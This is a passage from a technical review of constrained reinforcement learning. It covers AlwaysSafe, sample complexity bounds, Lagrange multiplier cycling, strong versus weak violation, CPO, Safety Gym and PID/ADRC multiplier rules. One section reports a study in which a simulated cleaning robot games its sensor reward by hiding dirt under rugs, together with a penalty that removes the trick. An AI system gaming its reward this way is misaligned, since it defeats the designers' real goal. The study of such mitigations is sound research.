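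The solution gives two policies. The abstract policy, which uses the merged frequencies, meets the limit whatever the unknown part of the model turns out to be, but it must treat merged states alike, which can reduce reward. The ground policy can distinguish all states, but it relies on optimistic estimates and may exceed the limit.

One of the paper's test problems illustrates the difference. The agent enters room 1 with probability 0.9 and room 2 otherwise. In both rooms, action $a$ costs 1 and action $b$ is free. Only $a$ earns a reward of 1 in room 1, and only $b$ does in room 2. The limit on expected cost is 0.1. Because the costs are the same in both rooms, the safety model merges the rooms. Suppose the agent has so far narrowed the probability of room 1 to between 0.8 and 1.

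| Policy | Probability of $a$ in room 1 | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy within the limit | 11.1% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Abstract policy | 10% (also in room 2) | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Ground policy | 12.5% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Ground policy with a tightened limit | 10% | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The ground policy exceeds the limit because it was calculated on the assumption that the agent reaches room 1 only 80 per cent of the time. AlwaysSafe therefore uses another linear program to calculate the highest cost the ground policy could have under any plausible model. In the simpler version of the algorithm, the agent follows the ground policy if this worst case is within the limit, and otherwise follows the abstract policy. Here the worst case is 0.125, which is above the limit, so the agent follows the abstract policy.

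The other version lowers the limit used in the program until the ground policy passes the test. It falls back on the abstract policy if no policy can meet the lowered limit. In the example, a limit of 0.08 is low enough, and the resulting policy earns more than the abstract one. As the plausible range narrows, the limit can rise back towards 0.1.

Simão and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, neither version ever follows a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit. They compared AlwaysSafe with OptCMDP on three small tasks, with 100 runs each. AlwaysSafe stayed within the limit on all three.

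In the first task, the agent moves between three states and may make an average of three moves in six steps. OptCMDP exceeded this limit and so earned more than the best policy that respects it. The version of AlwaysSafe that tightens the limit reached the best allowed performance, while the simpler version used only the abstract policy. The simpler version did the same in the two-room task. When its limit was set 10 per cent lower throughout, it switched to the ground policy after about 500 episodes but still earned less than the optimum. The version with adjustable tightening reached the optimum.

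In the third task, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and walking near the edge has a cost. OptCMDP exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes, while AlwaysSafe complied throughout and also lost less reward during learning. But AlwaysSafe had an advantage in this task. The cost depends on the agent's exact position, so its safety model was the full map, including all the transition probabilities that OptCMDP had to learn.

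The same task shows that a limit on expected cost does not limit the cost of each episode. The limit is 2, and Simão and colleagues describe an optimal policy that picks one of two paths with equal probability. According to the costs on the grid, one path has a total cost of 4 and the other has none. An agent that never exceeds the limit in expectation therefore incurs twice that amount in half of its episodes.

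The experiments also used narrower ranges for the estimates than the theory requires, so the proof does not cover the ground policies in these runs. With the wider ranges, the agent would probably have relied on cautious policies for longer. The abstract policy does not depend on the ranges, but it requires an accurate safety model.

### The price of strict compliance

A simulator lets the agent break the limit harmlessly while it learns, so only the final policy has to comply. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated how many simulated transitions this requires. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may miss both the best reward and the limit by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may miss the reward by $\varepsilon$ but must meet the limit. Up to constants and logarithms, the numbers are

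$$\text{relaxed: }\ \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad\text{strict: }\ \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

The relaxed version needs no more data than a problem without a constraint. The amount of data the strict version needs also depends on $\zeta$, the distance between the limit and the expected total of the most compliant policy. With $\gamma=0.9$, the strict version needs 100 times as much data as the relaxed version if $\zeta=1$, and 10,000 times as much if $\zeta=0.1$. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

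The extra data is needed because of the safety margin. The estimated model is never exact, so the algorithm must use a limit slightly stricter than the real one, and the margin must be larger than the estimation error. Each unit of margin reduces the reward by an amount that depends on the multiplier, which can be as large as about $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the margin has to be of the order of $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, so the estimation error must be that small too. The amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the error, which gives the extra factor of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2)$.

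Even strict feasibility holds only on average. The algorithm computes a series of policies, each optimal for one fixed multiplier, and returns a mixture of them. To use the mixture, the user draws one policy at random and follows it. For the machine, each policy could be "always fast" or "always slow". A mixture of one part fast to four parts slow meets the limit strictly, but one draw in five gives the user a machine that always runs fast.

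Later papers find the same dependence on $\zeta$ in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves an upper bound that grows as $1/\zeta^2$ for tasks without discounting. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) studies strict feasibility for several limits at once. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) does not assume a simulator that can start in any state, so the agent has to reach each state by acting. For episodes of $H$ steps, its bounds are of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ for relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility. All these results concern the policy at the end of learning, not the policies the agent follows during learning.

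### Compliance from the first episode

An agent that knows nothing about its actions cannot be sure of complying from the start. If the machine's operator does not know which of two unlabelled settings is slow, picking one at random has an expected cost of 0.5. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* notes that methods for safety during training typically assume known or stable dynamics, or a controller already known to be safe.

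An agent that knows one safe action can begin cautiously. If the operator knows that running slow has no cost and that running fast costs at most 1, the machine can run fast 20 per cent of the time from the first step and stay within the limit on average. If the cost of running fast turns out to be only 0.5, the share can later rise to 40 per cent. This approach uses the highest plausible cost, whereas OptCMDP uses the lowest. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) combines this pessimism about costs with optimism about rewards. It uses the word "hard" only for limits that hold in every episode, and aims to meet them while losing less reward than earlier methods.

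*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves compliance in every episode, including the first, for tasks whose rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. In the first episode, the agent gives enough weight $\lambda_0$ to behaviour with an expected cost of at most $\beta$ to satisfy

$$\lambda_0\beta+(1-\lambda_0)L\le\alpha$$

where $L$ is the highest possible cost and $\alpha$ is the limit. (Here $\lambda_0$ is a probability, not a multiplier.) For the machine, $\beta=0$, $L=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, so $\lambda_0$ has to be at least 0.8. In later episodes, an upper estimate of the learned policy's cost replaces $L$, which leaves more room for exploration. The proof holds with high probability, when the true costs and transitions lie within the estimated ranges.

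*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each policy exceed the limit by a bounded amount during an initial estimation phase. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent follows afterwards complies. The total violation is therefore at most the length of the estimation phase times the largest violation per episode, however long the agent continues to learn.

Two other recent methods extend compliance during training beyond the linear program. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws several plausible models of the environment and simulates the policy in each one. The policy must meet a tightened limit in every model, much as AlwaysSafe tests its ground policy against the worst plausible model. The paper proves that expected costs stay within the limit throughout learning.

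*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) changes the policy's parameters in small steps. Each step may cover at most half of the estimated distance to a limit, and a barrier term in the objective pushes the policy away from limits it approaches. With probability at least $1-T\delta$, where $T$ is the number of updates, every policy used during the run complies with the limits, including the slightly altered policies that the agent tries to find a better direction. For 99 per cent certainty of compliance over 1,000 updates, the designers must therefore set $\delta$ to 0.00001, and a smaller $\delta$ requires more samples for each update.

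## Lagrange multipliers learned during training

For tasks too large for the linear program, designers usually choose a primal-dual method. The agent alternates between improving its policy (the primal variable) and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ (the dual variable) to find the solution of the max-min problem described earlier. That solution meets the limit $d$, but the policies the agent follows before reaching the solution may exceed the limit.

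### The two updates

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, describes how to add a multiplier to almost any learning algorithm. For a policy gradient learner, the procedure is roughly as follows:

```
choose a starting value for λ and a step size η
repeat:
    run the current policy for a batch of episodes
    J_C ← average total cost per episode
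    λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))
    for every state s and action a in the batch:
        estimate the reward advantage A_R and the cost advantage A_C
        A ← (A_R − λ A_C) / (1 + λ)
        raise the score of a in s if A > 0, lower it if A < 0
```

The cost advantage $A_C$ measures how much more cost an action leads to than the policy's actions do on average. When $\lambda$ is zero, the policy update depends only on the reward. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the updates from growing with the multiplier. At $\lambda=9$, the cost has 90 per cent of the weight and the reward 10 per cent.

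A learned multiplier still needs tuning. According to OmniSafe, a large starting value or step size can leave the agent with a low reward, and a small one can lead to constraint violations.

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, update $\lambda$ after every episode. In the simplest design, the agent learns the value of the combined reward $r-\lambda c$. They point out that the agent then has to relearn its value estimates whenever $\lambda$ changes, which is slow. Their method estimates future reward and future cost separately and applies $\lambda$ only when the agent picks an action. The pseudocode above also keeps the two estimates separate.

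### When a fixed multiplier is enough

Designers can also skip the multiplier update and choose $\lambda$ themselves. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) does this for a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. A sensor gives the robot one point for each patch that stops looking dirty. The robot can earn the point by taking the dirt to the bin or by covering it with a rug. When Osei trained the robot on the sensor's reward alone, it covered two patches and took no dirt to the bin.

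Osei then fixed $\lambda$ at 2 and assigned a cost of 1 to each covered patch and to any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end of the episode. Covering a patch now scored $1-2=-1$ points, while delivering it still scored 1. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

The improvement came from both the penalty and demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, ordinary experience overwrote these demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the robot without a penalty. Osei describes the final policy as free of both tricks, but the reported total cost is 1 and the robot used no rugs, so it must have ended the episode with undelivered dirt.

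A fixed multiplier suits this task because the designer wants no violations and knows that each one gains one point, so any value clearly above 1 should work. A fixed multiplier does not suit the earlier machine that runs fast or slow, because that machine's limit allows some fast running.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, argue that tuning such weights by hand can be as hard as the learning problem, because a weight has no simple relation to the totals the final policy achieves. With a learned multiplier, designers set the limit and the algorithm searches for the weight.

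### Strong duality

The theoretical case for this search rests on a theorem that Paternain and colleagues proved. For each policy, the max-min problem takes the lowest value over $\lambda$. Suppose the order is reversed, so that the agent first finds the best policy for a given $\lambda$:

$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\big[\,J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\,\big]$$

This is an ordinary unconstrained problem with reward $r-\lambda c$ plus a constant. For every $\lambda\ge0$, $D(\lambda)$ is at least as large as the best reward within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit loses nothing from the second term. By the theorem, the lowest value of $D(\lambda)$ equals that best reward. This property is called strong duality, or a zero duality gap.

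For the machine, with its limit of 0.2, $D(\lambda)$ is the larger of $1-0.8\lambda$ (fast) and $0.4+0.2\lambda$ (slow). $D(\lambda)$ is lowest at $\lambda=0.6$, where both equal 0.52, the same reward as in the linear program's solution.

The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy satisfies every limit with some slack. The second assumption, known as Slater's condition, also puts an upper bound on the best multiplier. Running slow leaves a slack of 0.2, so $D(\lambda)$ is at least $0.4+0.2\lambda$, which exceeds 0.52 when $\lambda$ is above 0.6. With less slack, the same argument would give a bound higher than 0.6.

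The proof mixes the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits half and half. The mixture is the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of the original two. This policy meets the limit halfway between them, so the best reward for that limit is at least the average of the two best rewards. The graph of the best reward against the limit is therefore concave, and a straight line can touch it from above at any limit that some policy satisfies with room to spare. The slope of that line is the multiplier.

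Paternain and colleagues show that the result holds approximately for neural networks. If a network can come within $\varepsilon$ of any policy in every state, its occupancy measure differs from that policy's by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.001 can grow to 0.1. The result can fail when the agent must plan for an uncertain model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

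Strong duality concerns the value at the optimum. An agent that knew the best multiplier still would not know the best policy, because at $\lambda=0.6$ every mixture of the machine's two actions attains the maximum. The theorem also doesn't cover the iterates, the successive policies and multipliers that training produces. On the machine, these can cycle forever even when the agent knows every reward and cost exactly. A zero duality gap therefore doesn't guarantee that training with a learned multiplier will reach the optimal policy with unlimited data, although Girstl and colleagues write that it does.

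### A cycle of five episodes

Let each episode consist of one step. The agent chooses the better action for the current $\lambda$, and picks slow if the two are tied. It then updates the multiplier with a step size of 0.1:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+0.1\,(\text{cost}-0.2)\big)$$

A fast episode raises $\lambda$ by 0.08 and a slow one lowers it by 0.02. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, training goes as follows.

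| Episode | $\lambda$ when the agent chooses | Action | Cost minus limit, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0, 0.08, …, 0.56 | fast | +0.8 |
| 9 to 11 | 0.64, 0.62, 0.60 | slow | −0.2 |
| 12 | 0.58 | fast | +0.8 |
| 13 to 16 | 0.66, 0.64, 0.62, 0.60 | slow | −0.2 |
| 17 | 0.58 | fast | +0.8 |

The first eight episodes all have a cost of 1, five times the limit. Three slow episodes follow, and then a cycle of one fast and four slow episodes repeats for as long as training continues. The average cost over a cycle is 0.2, exactly the limit.

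The weak violation differs from the strong one in that episodes below the limit count as negative. For $K$ episodes with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$,

$$\text{weak}=\sum_{k=1}^K\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\qquad\qquad\text{strong}=\sum_{k=1}^K\max\big(0,\;J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

Over one cycle, the weak violation is $0.8-4\times0.2=0$ and the strong violation is 0.8. The four slow episodes cancel the fast one in the weak sum, an effect researchers call error cancellation. After 1,011 episodes (the first eleven and 200 cycles), the weak violation is 5.8 and the strong violation is 166.4.

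The weak violation stays small because the multiplier stays bounded. As long as $\lambda$ is never cut off at zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the weak violation so far. Here $\lambda$ remains between 0.58 and 0.66 once the cycle starts, so the weak violation remains between 5.8 and 6.6. Showing that the multiplier stays bounded is therefore enough to bound the weak violation, but not the strong violation.

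A smaller step size delays the cycle but does not remove it. With a step size of 0.01, the agent runs the machine fast for the first 75 episodes instead of the first eight, then repeats the same cycle of one fast episode and four slow ones. Starting $\lambda$ at a higher value avoids the early violations but can waste reward. If $\lambda$ starts at 2, the agent runs the machine slow for the first 71 episodes.

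Despite the cycle, the method converges on average, meaning that the average cost and reward approach the optimal values. The last iterate, which is the policy the user has when training stops, does not converge. It is either "always fast" or "always slow", never the best policy, which runs fast 20 per cent of the time. Drawing a policy at random from all those produced during training, as Vaswani and colleagues do, could still give the user "always fast". Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, also object that storing all the policies requires a lot of memory.

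They demonstrate the cycling on a task much like the machine. One action earns a reward of 1, the other satisfies a requirement, and the agent must choose the second at least 70 per cent of the time. An established primal-dual method oscillated around the solution throughout 1,000 updates. That method uses a softmax policy and changes its scores gradually, so the cycling can occur even when the policy does not jump between two extremes.

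### Damping the cycle

Müller and colleagues stop the swings by adding two terms to the objective:

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and $\tau$ is a small positive weight. The policy maximises this regularised objective, so the entropy term favours mixing actions. The multiplier minimises it, so the last term penalises large $\lambda$. The two terms give the problem a single solution, whereas without them every mixture was equally good at $\lambda=0.6$.

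In the updates, the new terms act like friction. Before the usual change, each update multiplies $\lambda$ and the differences between the scores by $1-\eta\tau$, where $\eta$ is the step size:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;(1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

The following figures come from applying these updates to the machine with $\eta=0.1$, not from the paper. They assume known costs and small swings near the solution.

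| $\tau$ | Expected cost at the solution | $\lambda$ at the solution | Size of each swing relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.60 | 113% |
| 0.01 | 0.206 | 0.61 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.70 | 28% |

Without friction, the swings grow slowly. With $\tau=0.1$ they die out quickly, but the machine settles at a cost of 0.27, above its limit of 0.2. The multiplier stops changing only when the excess cost equals $\tau\lambda$, so a smaller $\tau$ brings the solution closer to the limit, but it also weakens the damping. A smaller $\tau$ therefore requires a smaller step size $\eta$. With $\tau=0.01$, doubling $\eta$ to 0.2 would make the swings grow again.

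This conflict makes the method slow in theory. To get a last policy within $\varepsilon$ of both the best reward and the limit, Müller and colleagues set $\tau$ proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ and $\eta$ proportional to $\varepsilon^6$, and need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ updates. This result assumes the agent can calculate each policy's value exactly.

If the agent has to learn the rewards, costs and transitions, it uses optimistic estimates of them, as OptCMDP does. With high probability, the strong violation over $K$ episodes and the shortfall in reward, counted in the same strict way, are then each at most a constant times $K^{0.93}$. Efroni and colleagues had left open whether an efficient primal-dual method could achieve any bound that grows more slowly than $K$ without letting errors cancel, and this method was the first to do so. However, the bound on the average violation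 per episode shrinks only as $K^{-0.07}$, so reducing it to a tenth takes about $10^{14}$ times as many episodes.

The proof requires finite sets of states and actions, because the agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. It also requires that a strictly feasible policy exist, although the agent doesn't need to know one. But the settings in the theorem depend on that policy's slack and on the total number of episodes, so designers need an estimate of the slack and have to fix the number of episodes in advance.

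#### Simulations

Müller and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated tasks with five states, five actions and five steps. They made the reward conflict with the constraint, because otherwise the agent could easily satisfy the constraint and no swings would appear. The ordinary primal-dual method kept exceeding the limit during training. The swings faded and the policy settled under the regularised method.

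However, the ordinary method did better on weak violation, so someone comparing the two methods on that measure would have chosen the ordinary one, even though it never stopped violating the constraints. Changing its learning rate altered the frequency of its oscillations but not their size.

The researchers did not use the settings from their theorem, which would have needed very many episodes to show any benefit. They tried six configurations for each algorithm and reported the best. The experiments show that damping works on small tasks, but the $K^{0.93}$ bound does not apply to these configurations.

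### A quadratic penalty

An earlier method from the same group has a much better bound but needs more from its designers. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces the linear penalty with a quadratic one. In each episode the agent chooses the policy that maximises

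$$J_R(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)^2$$

and then updates $\lambda$ in the usual way. For the machine, the quadratic term makes one particular mixture the best choice. With the same start and step size as in the cycle, and with known costs, the machine runs fast for seven episodes. In the eighth it runs fast with a probability of 60 per cent, which raises $\lambda$ to 0.6. From the ninth episode on it runs fast exactly 20 per cent of the time. The strong violation stops growing at 6.0.

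When the agent has to learn the costs and transitions, the strong violation is at most on the order of $\sqrt K$. However, the designers must supply a policy that strictly satisfies the limits, along with a lower bound on its slack. The agent first follows only this policy, until its model is accurate enough. Müller and colleagues give the example of a racing car that must stay on the track, where the safe policy could be to drive very slowly.

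The second drawback is that each episode requires more computation. With a linear penalty, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r-\lambda c$. The quadratic penalty depends on the total cost, so it cannot be divided among the steps of an episode. The researchers solve this problem with the conditional gradient method, which the pandemic study adapts for its hard guidelines. Each iteration of the method requires solving an ordinary planning problem.

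### Improvements in 2026

Recent work by Lu and colleagues reduces the number of updates needed for a good final policy. It starts from dual descent, which solves the problem almost completely for each value of $\lambda$ before updating $\lambda$. This avoids swings but takes many policy updates for every change in $\lambda$. Lu and colleagues observe that a small step in $\lambda$ barely changes the best regularised policy. An agent that starts from its previous policy is therefore already close to the new best policy and needs only one policy update to keep up.

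Their method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ updates to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms. Reducing the error by a factor of ten therefore takes about 3,200 times as many updates, compared with ten billion times under the 2024 bound. With $m$ policy updates for every change in $\lambda$, the exponent falls to $2+3/2^m$, which is 2.75 when $m=2$ and approaches 2 as $m$ grows. In their version of the machine-like task, the method reached the solution without lasting swings.

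These figures count policy updates, and the main results assume exact values. They also cover only the final policy, so they are most useful for training in a simulator. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) considers agents that learn from experience and observes that a guarantee for all sufficiently late policies would also bound the strong violation. A guarantee for one chosen policy would not bound it, because the policies before it could still oscillate.

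Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, address the violations during learning. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, makes the limit stricter by a safety margin that shrinks over time, in addition to regularising both variables. In episode $k$, the violation is at most

$$\max\big(0,\;\text{distance from the regularised solution}+\text{bias from regularisation}-\text{margin}\big)$$

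Earlier methods with margins needed them to cover only the total violation. FlexDOME's margin has to cover the errors in each episode, so it must shrink no faster than they do. Both the margin and the weight $\tau$ shrink as $k^{-1/6}$, so halving them takes 64 times as many episodes.

| Method | Strong violation over $K$ episodes | Reward shortfall | Strictly feasible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian (2023) | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | must be known |
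| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | must exist |
| FlexDOME (2026) | nearly constant | $K^{5/6}$ | must exist |

FlexDOME's total violation barely grows with the number of episodes, but it can still be very large. The proof allows a violation in every episode until the margin is smaller than half the slack. For five-step episodes, this initial period lasts at least on the order of two million episodes, ignoring constant factors and setting the other problem-dependent quantities to 1.

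Zuo and colleagues compared FlexDOME with the ordinary primal-dual method and a regularised competitor on random tasks with 20 states, five actions and five steps. FlexDOME kept its violations close to zero, while those of the other two kept accumulating. When the limit was fixed, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than the regularised competitor. The swings returned when FlexDOME ran without regularisation, so the margin alone was not enough. The researchers multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical value was too cautious. The experiments support combining regularisation with a margin, but the near-constant bound does not cover an agent with such a small margin.

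### What a sublinear bound allows

A bound on the strong violation is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average violation per episode then approaches zero, which rules out an endless cycle like the machine's. Müller and colleagues show that if the strong violation is at most $B$, then at most $B/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more.

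With a bound of $\sqrt K$ and a constant of 1, the total violation over a million episodes is at most 1,000. At most 10,000 episodes, or 1 per cent, can therefore exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. A bound of $K^{0.93}$ would allow 3.8 million such episodes, more than the total number, so after a million episodes it does not yet rule out a violation of this size in every one.

The machine could reach a strong violation of 1,000 either by running fast all the time in 1,250 of the million episodes or by exceeding the limit by 0.001 in every episode. Designers who care about small violations can train the agent with a slightly stricter limit, so that an agent that slightly exceeds the stricter limit still meets the real one. The share of episodes that violate the real limit then also approaches zero, but some episodes may still violate it during training.

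## Violations measured during training

The bounds on strong violation apply to agents that can keep a separate estimate for every state and action. For agents that use neural networks, most evidence comes from experiments in which researchers record the cost of each training episode and compare it with the limit.

### A limit on every update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to meet the limit, at least approximately. Their algorithm, CPO, never learns a multiplier over time. At each update it looks for the best new policy $\pi$ near the current policy $\pi_k$:

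$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[A_R(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

Here $A_R$ and $A_C$ are the reward and cost advantages under the current policy. The expectations are over states visited under the current policy and actions drawn from the new one. The last condition defines a trust region by limiting the average Kullback-Leibler divergence $\bar D$, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, to at most $\delta$.

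The left side of the cost condition predicts the new policy's total cost. The prediction is accurate for small changes, but a new policy also reaches new states. If a robot starts turning left at a junction, the old data contain little about what lies on the left. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state, ignoring the sign. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound says nothing at these settings.

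A stricter update, which penalises every change to the policy, would guarantee full compliance in theory. Achiam and colleagues rejected it because its steps would be too small to be practical. Even the looser update takes too much computation to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO replaces the reward and the cost with linear functions of the weights, and the divergence with a quadratic one. It estimates these functions from sampled episodes, then shortens the step until the cost condition holds, but it checks the condition on the same samples. If no step within the trust region can meet the limit, the update leaves out the reward and only reduces the cost.

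To leave a margin for these errors, the researchers used an extra cost in most experiments. This cost is a learned model's estimate of the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, CPO, on simulated robots that had to run in circles while staying inside a safe strip, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. The robots ranged from a moving point to a simple humanoid. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task. A primal-dual method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. On one task, a four-legged robot trained with the primal-dual method approximately met the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and the cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust.

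Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the moving point within its limit but reduced its reward substantially. Fixed penalties were no easier to set. The four-legged robot incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

Most of these learning curves show the cost with the extra term included, because CPO limited that version of the cost. In a separate comparison on the original cost, CPO nearly met the limit without the extra term and did better with it.

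### Safety Gym

Two years later, CPO did worse in a broader test, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). This suite of 18 simulated benchmark tasks measures how well agents avoid serious mistakes while they learn. The layout of obstacles and goals changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared CPO with two widely used policy gradient algorithms, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both limit how far each update can change the policy. They ran each of these two algorithms with and without a learned multiplier. To their surprise, CPO performed poorly compared with the multiplier methods, although Achiam had led the work on CPO. A likely reason is that CPO's linear predictions and sampled estimates are less accurate when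 the layout keeps changing.

Ray and colleagues also proposed a standard way to report results. Some earlier papers, including the one on CPO, had compared learning curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes. Others had counted how often the agent entered an undesired state during training. Ray and colleagues endorse the second approach and recommend reporting the final policy's reward, its compliance, and the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training. The cost rate has to include everything the agent did, not just separate test episodes in which it behaves more cautiously.

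The cost rate measures harm well if each unit of cost is equally bad. It is less suited to measuring compliance, because low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones and hide swings like those of the earlier machine.

### Three rules for the multiplier

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed measures to compare three ways of updating a multiplier. It treats training as a feedback loop, like a thermostat that turns up the heating when the room is too cold.

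The ordinary rule for updating $\lambda$ adds up past violations, a method engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The agent then keeps reducing its cost for longer than it needs to. By the time $\lambda$ has fallen again, the agent may already have found a new way to earn reward at a higher cost.

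A PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, adds two faster responses. With $g_t=J_C(\pi_t)-d$ for the violation at update $t$, the rule is

$$\lambda_t=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,g_t+K_I\sum_{i\le t}g_i+K_D\,(g_t-g_{t-1})\Big)$$

The first term responds to the current violation and the last to how fast the cost is changing. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost jumps from 25 to 45 for four updates. With the settings from the experiments, the ordinary rule raises $\lambda$ by 0.7 per update, to a total of 2.8. The PID rule raises it by 2.4 at once. When the cost returns to 25, the PID rule drops most of the increase immediately, while the ordinary rule keeps all of it until the cost falls below the limit. (These figures leave out the smoothing of costs that the experiments also used.)

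The third rule comes from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from control engineering. It makes two changes. The first is a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost $J_0$ and approaches the limit gradually. If the cost is steady at the start, the target is

$$r(t)=d+(J_0-d)\,(1+ct)\,e^{-ct}$$

where $c$ sets the speed. For a starting cost of 65, a limit of 25 and $c=0.1$, the target is about 54 after 10 units of time, 33 after 30 and just under 27 after 50. This avoids a sudden jump in the multiplier at the start, but an agent that follows the target exactly is still above the limit. Designers who want eventual compliance can aim the target slightly below the limit.

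The second change is an observer, a running estimate of everything that moves the cost apart from the multiplier. For example, if the cost keeps rising even though $\lambda$ is high, the estimate grows and raises $\lambda$. With the observer included, the update rule has the same three terms as PID, but they are measured against the moving target, and the algorithm adjusts their strengths using the observed costs.

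Zhang and colleagues therefore describe PID as a special case of their rule, but their conversion does not cover every PID controller. Their theory requires all the ADRC gains to be positive, and the conversion equations have no such solution for the gains of their own PID baseline ($K_P=0.1$, $K_I=K_D=0.01$).

#### Violation rates

The researchers trained three simulated robots on four tasks each, with a limit of 25 on the cost of an episode. They combined each multiplier rule with four learning algorithms and used five random seeds. In CarButton, a small car has to press the correct button and avoid hazards and moving obstacles. In RacecarGoal, a faster car has to reach a goal without entering dangerous zones. The violation rate is the share of training episodes that cost more than 25. These are the results for PPO:

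| Task | Multiplier rule | Violation rate | Average excess | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | ordinary | 90% | 59.8 | 84.1 |
| CarButton | PID | 85% | 45.3 | 69.0 |
| CarButton | ADRC | 50% | 14.8 | 34.2 |
| RacecarGoal | ordinary | 81% | 31.2 | 54.2 |
| RacecarGoal | PID | 72% | 27.1 | 49.0 |
| RacecarGoal | ADRC | 47% | 12.3 | 30.1 |

ADRC reduced violations considerably, but about half of all training episodes still exceeded the limit. The violation rates also varied between seeds, with standard deviations of 17 to 25 percentage points.

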